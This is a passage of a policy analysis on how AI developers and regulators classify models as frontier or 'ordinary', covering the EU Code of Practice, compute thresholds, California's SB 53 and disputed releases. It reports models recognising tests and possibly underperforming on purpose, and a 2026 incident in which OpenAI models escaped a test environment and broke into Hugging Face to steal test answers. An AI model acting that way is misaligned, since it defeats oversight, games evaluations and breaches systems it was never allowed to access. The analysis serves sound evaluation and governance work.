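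The drafters included an exemption much like this one, for companies that search early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and still can't find an evaluator. But they also exempted similarly safe models, even when evaluators are available. interface had argued that a firm requirement would give new evaluation organisations the confidence to enter the market and would bring down costs. Each exempt model means less work for those organisations, so the exemption for similarly safe models, which is justified partly by the shortage of evaluators, could help prolong that shortage.

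The drafters' principle of proportionality partly justifies the exemption, since paying for redundant tests would be a poor way to create a market for outside evaluators. The principle is less convincing for alignment, because a weaker model may behave worse in ways that only new tests would find. The AI Office could have outside evaluators test a sample of exempt models. Companies would then have more reason to apply the rule carefully, and evaluators would still get some of the work.

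### Guidance and use in 2026

There is little official guidance yet on interpreting the similarly safe rule. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives a detailed legal analysis of another part of the chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The similarly safe rule doesn't appear to have an equivalent. METR (2025) included a section on similarly safe models in an example framework for companies following the Code, but the example has no official status.

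No developer appears to have said publicly that it has relied on the rule. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because a developer explains its use of the rule in a report to the AI Office and may not have to publish even a summary.

On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. Some of these covered independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market, which are duties the rule can remove. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the recipients, whom the Commission hasn't named, included developers of some of the most advanced models. If any of them had skipped external evaluation under the rule, the AI Office could now be examining their reasons. If a company's answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

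### The AI Act's computation threshold

Before using the similarly safe rule, a company needs to know whether the Act's rules on systemic risk apply to its model. The Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced general-purpose models, so the comparison is with the industry's frontier, not the company's own. In practice, classification starts with computation, because the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

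The Code's drafters have doubts about this threshold. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes a statement by the nine chairs and vice-chairs, who had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. The threshold may have been suitable when it applied to a handful of models, but they cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They suggested raising it, giving companies a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and considering measures of capability as well as computation. They also wanted the Commission to make clear that it would enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier. According to Campos, the chairs had publicly suggested a threshold of 10^26.

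Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were also pushing for a higher threshold, in their case to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or hardware.

The Commission has been slow to revise the threshold. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models would probably exceed the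 threshold in the coming months. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July don't appear to have changed the threshold.

A low threshold matters more because the similarly safe rule does little for newcomers. A large developer with ten models above 10^25 operations can concentrate on assessing its strongest, but ten companies with one such model each may all have to do full assessments, even if every model is well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would help these companies.

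### California and "substantially modified" models

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that such a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

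A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This applies to every new model above the threshold, whether or not it pushes the developer's own frontier, so a model weaker than its predecessor still needs a report.

A company might therefore have to publish a report in California on a model that it treats as similarly safe in Europe. The California report would then partly make up for the missing European summary. California wouldn't require a report on a model between the two thresholds, so its developer might send a detailed report to the AI Office without being legally required to publish anything about the model's risks in either place.

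Whether an existing model requires a new report depends largely on what counts as a substantial modification, and the law doesn't appear to set a measure. Retraining a model so that it is much better at hacking could count, as could connecting it to powerful new tools or removing one of its safeguards. The last two would leave the weights unchanged but could still make the model much more dangerous. Because a new model always requires a report, developers have some incentive to describe a release as a minor update to an existing one.

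The EU's Code gives more guidance on changes. A company has to update a model's report if a change seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power when the model is in use. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the new assessment and the report before making the change available on the market. This standard also relies on judgement, but it depends on whether the case for safety still holds rather than on how much the model has changed.

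New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law in requiring developers to register with the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What computation misses, and why laws still use it

Like developers' earlier computation triggers, legal thresholds measure the computation used to train a model rather than its abilities. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train this year would take 10^25 next year. A model with the same abilities would then no longer exceed the EU's threshold, which covers only models above 10^25.

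A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, even though their models may be years behind the best ones. Raising the threshold would exclude more of these models but also miss more of the capable models that were trained efficiently, and lowering it would do the reverse.

Training computation is also a poor measure of a model's particular strengths and behavior. Two models trained with the same number of operations could differ greatly in their knowledge of biology, their honesty and their safeguards. A developer can make a model more capable by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer, without changing the training total. The total doesn't depend on how many people use the model, either.

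Legislators still have good reasons to use training compute. A company can estimate the figure before training starts and so know in advance which rules will apply. California's law covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and at that point there are no test scores to compare. A count of operations is also harder to dispute than a judgement about whether a model is significantly more capable, and finding it doesn't require dangerous tests.

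Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly applies to companies that can afford the paperwork. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes it as a "light-touch" bill aimed at "the largest developers of the most powerful models". A rough measure may be good enough for that purpose. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and can recommend updates.

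A threshold works best as a first filter, followed by tests of what the model can do. The EU's rules follow roughly this order. Computation brings a model into scope, and the similarly safe rule then adjusts how much outside scrutiny it receives. But a company whose model is above the threshold because the number is outdated can't use the similarly safe rule to leave the systemic-risk regime. It has to contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, which is why the chairs wanted a quick way to do so.

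## How a frontier model comes to be classed as ordinary

Under both the EU's Code and Anthropic's own policy, the developer judges whether its new model goes beyond an earlier one, and it can be wrong in either direction. No publicly known catastrophe appears to have resulted from classing a frontier-pushing model as ordinary, but several possible causes of that error have already affected real assessments.

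### Weak elicitation

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) warns that weak elicitation produces false negatives, in which evaluators fail to get a model to do something and wrongly conclude that it can't.

Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 on speeding up low-level code shows how much a model's result can depend on its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). The mark was a 300-fold speed-up, equivalent to about 40 hours of expert work. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one. The standard result must have been below 214-fold, well short of the mark. Anthropic had both results and conceded that its case for ruling out the AI research threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model", but a developer that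 had tried only the standard scaffold would have had no reason to make that concession.

Unequal effort can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a reference model could score 70 at its best, and evaluators who have worked with it for months get 68. The new model could score 76, but after a week they get only 65. The developer would class the new model as ordinary even though its best score is six points higher.

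Evaluators usually know the older model better, so this kind of gap is likely. The Frontier Model Forum notes that for incremental improvements, developers may be able to use previous assessments to estimate the gains from better elicitation, while bigger jumps may call for more experiments. Relying on previous assessments saves work if the new model really is an incremental improvement, but the developer has to assume that it is before testing has established it.

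How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. To assess misuse, evaluators need to elicit at least as much capability as a likely attacker could, and testing a version of the model without safety training gives them an advantage. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify a claim that their elicitation meets this standard. To assess whether a model will cause harm on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to measure themselves against, so they have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way for evaluators to show that they have done so.

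### Improvements after the assessment

A correct classification can go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. Prompting methods also tend to improve quickly after a release, when many more people experiment with the model. The Forum suggests leaving a buffer for such gains or treating results as valid for a limited time.

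Suppose a reference model scored 70 in its full assessment, a new model scores 66, and a tool released three months later adds 6 points to both. The models now score 76 and 72, both above the 70 that the risk analysis covered, so the developer needs to reassess both. It won't notice this if it only compares the two models, because the new one still ranks below the reference model and so still looks ordinary.

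Giving a model more computation while it works can have a similar effect. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which use the same underlying model but run more computation in parallel on each request. It didn't rerun its safety tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 because it considered the standard version's results strong proxies. The GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, keeps the general argument, but OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately in certain cases where it judged that the extra computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. OpenAI therefore accepts that more computation at run time can make an earlier finding unreliable, even when the weights are identical.

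Further training changes the weights themselves. When Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune worried that this might leave out versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. Such versions can behave very differently from the original model. OpenAI has backed off a commitment to test fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, is quoted by CyberScoop as saying that people could disagree about whether such tests are needed, but that he wanted OpenAI to be clearer about the change.

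Attackers can also combine models. One model might be good at generating ideas but poor at carrying them out, and another the reverse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that assessments of individual models can miss the risk from using the two together. Each model's developer could class it correctly without assessing what an attacker can do with both.

### Models that recognise tests

A model might behave differently when it recognises a test, and it might also deliberately score below its ability. Anthropic checked a sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 and found no explicit underperformance. But it warned that underperformance "could easily go undetected" if it was subtle and the model didn't put it into words.

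Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but Anthropic found that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much awareness of testing that it couldn't reach a formal assessment in the time it had. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. These results cast more doubt on the test findings about the model's behaviour than on those about its abilities.

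Deliberate underperformance is an especially difficult problem for classification because evaluators expect low scores from an ordinary model and so have little reason to investigate them. The Frontier Model Forum says that surprisingly low early results may also call for more thorough testing, since the cause could be a faulty set-up or a model deliberately underperforming. Mowshowitz suggests comparing a model's dangerous skills with related harmless ones, because the two should improve together. He was suspicious of Opus 4.6 because it scored 60% on a creative biology test, up from 52% for Opus 4.5, without the improvement he expected on more dangerous tasks.

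A mismatch like this can have innocent causes, such as a developer deliberately leaving dangerous material out of training. It is still a warning sign, and checking for it takes little extra work because the developer already has both sets of scores.

### Gradual drift

A developer can class every release as ordinary, follow its own rule each time, and end up with a model far beyond anything it has fully assessed. Suppose the rule allows a new model to exceed its predecessor by up to 3 points on some index without a full assessment. Ten releases later, the newest model can be 30 points above the only one the developer fully assessed. With a margin of ε points and n releases, the limit is

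c(Mₙ) ≤ c(M₀) + n × ε

where M₀ is the fully assessed model, Mₙ is the nth release after it, and c is the score. The limit rises with every release.

A fixed reference model, like the one in Anthropic's 2024 policy, prevents this, because the reference changes only when another model gets a full assessment. The table shows what happens if every release gains 3 points.

| Release | Points above the starting model | Points above the previous release | Points above the last fully assessed model | Full assessment under the fixed-reference rule? |
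|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

If the developer compares each model only with the previous release, it never does a full assessment. With a fixed reference, it fully assesses five of ten releases, and no model that skips a full assessment is more than 3 points above one that had it. If five is too many, the developer can widen the margin to 10 points. It would then fully assess only the fourth and eighth releases, and no model without a full assessment would be more than 9 points above one that had it. Unlike comparison with the previous release alone, a fixed reference lets the developer limit how much progress can accumulate without a full assessment.

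Anthropic's current policy allows some drift, because each model in a series of modest releases could be covered only by a system card and then serve as the reference for the next. The regular Risk Reports limit how long this can go on.

Developers often use the previous model as a baseline. In its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-5.2 Thinking, the previous Thinking model, as the main comparison. OpenAI documented GPT-5.1 in an addendum with updated baseline safety results.

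But OpenAI also has capability thresholds, which don't change when a new model comes out. It judged an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, very capable in cybersecurity but below its High threshold, which it expected its models to cross soon. It then treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Fixed thresholds therefore limit drift, but only in the areas that have them and only if the tests can show how close a model is to the threshold.

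A similar drift can happen across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken collectively. If each company accepts slightly more risk than its riskiest rival, these small increases can add up to a large increase in the risk they all accept.

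### Commercial pressure

Developers classify their own models, and they usually want to release them soon. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The study assessed written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

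According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers keep the teams that assess models separate from the teams that build them, and some may also separate the assessors from the people who make the final decision. This separation offers some protection, but they all still work for a company that is waiting to launch a product.

The staff survey on Opus 4.6 shows how developers rely on judgement when tests can no longer settle the question. Mowshowitz quotes the system card on how Anthropic reached its count of none out of 16. At first, two employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and three more thought it likely with three months of improvements.

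Anthropic contacted all five because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with these. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Checking those answers was reasonable, but if nobody questioned the other eleven as closely, Anthropic was more likely to correct mistakes that would have raised the model's classification than mistakes that had lowered it. Mowshowitz wonders whether the five took the follow-up as a reminder of how much depended on their answers. He also objects to the survey asking whether replacement was more likely than not, because ruling out a threshold requires confidence that the model hasn't reached it.

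Outside testers work to the same launch schedule. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, which Mowshowitz thinks is only enough time for limited automated tests. Finding no problems in that time doesn't rule them out.

A developer can class a frontier model as ordinary without acting in bad faith. When the evidence is ambiguous, someone has to decide, and the release can go ahead on time only if they decide the model is ordinary.

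### Comparing the two errors

A developer can use a simple calculation to decide when lighter treatment makes sense. Let p be the chance that the model is really beyond the frontier, and m the chance that, if so, only full testing would reveal a danger in time. L is the loss if nobody finds the danger, and C is the cost of full testing, including the delay. Lighter treatment is justified only when

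p × m × L < C

Suppose full testing costs $2 million, the loss would be $10 billion, and m is 1%. If there is a 5% chance that the model is beyond the frontier, the expected loss from skipping the full tests is $5 million, so the developer should run them. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $1 million and lighter treatment is reasonable. The expected loss equals the cost of testing when the chance is 2%, so in this example the developer needs to be at least 98% sure that the model is ordinary to skip them.

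The same numbers help explain commercial pressure. The developer pays the whole cost of testing, but other people would suffer most of the loss from a catastrophe. If the developer expects to bear a tenth of that loss, its expected loss at p = 5% is only $500,000. A company considering only its own interests would skip a $2 million test that is worth $5 million to everyone combined.

The hardest number to estimate is p, because the developer gets it mainly from the quick tests that might be misleading. If weak elicitation has made the model look less capable than it is, the estimate of p will also be too low. The developer should therefore raise its estimate when it has spent little effort on elicitation or when the model often recognises tests. Releasing the model gradually and monitoring it well can reduce m, since the developer might then find the danger some other way.

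### The case against testing everything fully

Even with errors this costly, full testing is not worth its cost for every model. For a small model far behind the frontier, p might be 0.1%. In the example above, the expected loss would then be $100,000, a twentieth of what the tests cost.

Evaluators' time is also limited. An outside team with 60 working days a year could spend three days on each of twenty models, or twelve days on each of the five strongest. The UK AI Security Institute had three days for Opus 4.6. If every release were entitled to the same outside scrutiny, the models that most needed twelve days would get three.

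The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can finish a relative capability assessment within days, while testing for particular bottlenecks can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if early results are worrying. It says threat simulations are extremely resource-intensive and may not be informative for every model. It suggests running them periodically to estimate the risk from the whole ecosystem, then applying the results to representative models.

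Delay can also leave people using a worse model. Sonnet 5 resisted hidden instructions on web pages far better than Sonnet 4.6, so several more weeks of testing would have kept people on a model that attackers could manipulate more easily.

These arguments are strong for models well behind the frontier but much weaker for a borderline model like Opus 5.5, because there p might be close to one half.

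### Disputed releases in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the company justified this by saying GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks.

Comparing GPT-4.1 with o3 and o4-mini was reasonable, though limited. OpenAI had assessed o3 and o4-mini under its Preparedness Framework, and its Safety Advisory Group found that neither reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than both models in all three areas, it was below the threshold too.

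But OpenAI's public argument was about benchmarks in general, and GPT-4.1 was a large improvement over some earlier models. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that it scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on a test of fixing real software. Without a safety report, readers couldn't check whether it had also improved in a dangerous area, or whether it behaved as well as o3. GPT-4.1 was probably an ordinary model in OpenAI's own terms, and no severe harm from it is publicly known. The dispute was mostly about whether being ordinary is a good enough reason not to publish a safety report.

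Google's treatment of Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to defend. Fortune (2025) reported that the company promoted it as its most capable model yet, leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, anyone could use the model for free from 25 March 2025, but Google published no information about safety testing. On 3 April, the head of product for Gemini said that there was no model card because the release was "experimental". That label had much the same effect as classing the model as ordinary, though Google didn't claim that it was.

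Google DeepMind published a six-page model card three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5, and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". The company replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments. It added that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, Nolan reports.

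If that is right, the model had been tested and only the publication was late, but the results were still worth knowing. In a later comparison of developers' tests, the Future of Life Institute records that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google's early-warning threshold for helping with cyber attacks, though it didn't reach the capability level. If the March version was already that capable, the public had a model close to that level for weeks without a safety report. No severe harm is known to have followed.

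Developers sometimes release a model without a safety report and without saying how they classed it. According to Nolan (2025), xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. The Future of Life Institute later cited a model card for Grok 4 dated August. The institute's comparison lists no published dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Outsiders can't dispute how a company classed its models if the company publishes neither the tests nor the classification.

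### Disputed releases in 2026

OpenAI's precautionary High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity led to a dispute in February 2026 about long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. The group claimed that this broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

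OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" but that the extra safeguards were only for models that also had long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project countered that a less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

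OpenAI didn't help its case when its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) promoted the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's case, because a model can do such tasks under supervision without being able to work alone for days. But the classification depended on where OpenAI drew the line between these two abilities, and it had only indirect tests to guide it. California's attorney general wouldn't say whether there was an investigation, and no severe harm from this model is publicly known.

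A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for Pro and, to the writers' knowledge, had not run safety tests on Pro either. They traced the practice back to at least o3-pro, in 2025.

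OpenAI may have run tests of GPT-5.4 Pro that it didn't publish. It generally held, as with GPT-5, that results for the standard setting were strong proxies for the Pro setting. That argument is weakest when the Pro setting makes the model the strongest available, because nobody has assessed a stronger one that could set an upper limit. OpenAI partly addressed this weakness the next month by testing GPT-5.5 Pro separately. No severe harm from GPT-5.4 Pro is publicly known.

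The July dispute involved actual harm. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several safety experts said the models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold. At that threshold, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards.

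The wording of the threshold was open to interpretation. A model can meet it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

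Neither model was ordinary in the usual sense, so the dispute was about how high to class them. The break-in was the main evidence for the higher class, so it is unfair to assume that OpenAI should have known beforehand that the models belonged there. The criticism about autonomy is harder to answer. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, which OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do, and Johnston asked where the corresponding safeguards were. OpenAI later called GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, which implies that it had never put GPT-5.6 Sol in that class.

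### Reviewing the classification from outside

An outside reviewer could check how a developer classed a model without repeating all the developer's tests, but would need to know which reference model the developer used, which abilities it compared, and how hard it tried to elicit each model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that third-party experts review the justifications. For an ordinary model, one of those assumptions would be that the quick tests give a fair comparison.

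Barnett and Thiergart would go further and halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. By their own account, nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions about models acting autonomously, so a strict version of this rule could stop much frontier work. Under a milder version, a developer that failed the review would have to do a full assessment, including the tests it had hoped to skip by classing its model as ordinary.

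Reviewers would need enough time to do a useful review, and Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that developers don't always give them enough. The review would also have to cover the substance of the decision, unlike Anthropic's annual compliance review.

### Publishing the reasons

Publishing a classification and the reasons for it takes less work than almost any test. A useful statement would name the reference model, give both models' scores in each dangerous area, and describe any differences in tools or elicitation. OpenAI gave a one-sentence reason for GPT-4.1, which readers could check only against general benchmarks. Its explanation for GPT-5.5 Pro was also short, but there OpenAI said which setting the main tests covered and why it tested the other one separately in some cases.

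Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers keep a similar record of changes to the frameworks themselves, with reasons, because without one outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. Such a record would have addressed Adler's complaint about fine-tuned models.

Published reasons matter more where the law penalises companies for breaking their own commitments. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. But such a law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since they are less likely to break a promise that has several possible meanings. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex relied partly on such an ambiguity.

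### Random full tests of ordinary models

A developer or regulator could choose some ordinary models at random and test them as fully as frontier-pushing ones. Suppose a company classes 20 models as ordinary, two of them wrongly, and a regulator fully tests four. The chance that the four include at least one of the two is

1 − (18 × 17 × 16 × 15) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 37%

A sample this small would miss both mistakes more often than not, so random testing can't replace careful sorting. Its main benefit would be showing how often the quick comparison is wrong, which nobody seems to know. If 50 random tests found no errors, the developer would have a much better argument for its lighter process. A developer that doesn't know which models will be tested also has more reason to sort all of them carefully.

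A regulator could weight the sample toward models close to the frontier, where mistakes are most likely. This isn't far from existing practice, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may already run evaluations outside their required schedule to check the findings of other assessments.

### Reclassifying a model after release

A developer should also be able to change a model's class after release. Useful triggers for a review would include a new tool, further training, a large increase in the computation the model can use, or an incident in which it did something its assessment had ruled out. The developer could also set an expiry date for each classification, because users might make many small improvements that never trigger a review.

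Someone other than the developer can notice that a frontier model has been classed as ordinary. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* recommends that an independent team quickly assess the risks of models once they are public. The team could start with models that have no system card, and it wouldn't need the developer's agreement to begin. However, it would have to test each model with its safeguards in place, so it might underestimate what the underlying model can do.

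How well reassessment works depends on the type of risk and on how the company released the model. The Frontier Model Forum observes that being able to modify a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model within hours. If people have already downloaded the weights, the company can change the model's class but can't take back the copies, so it needs to be more certain of the classification before release.
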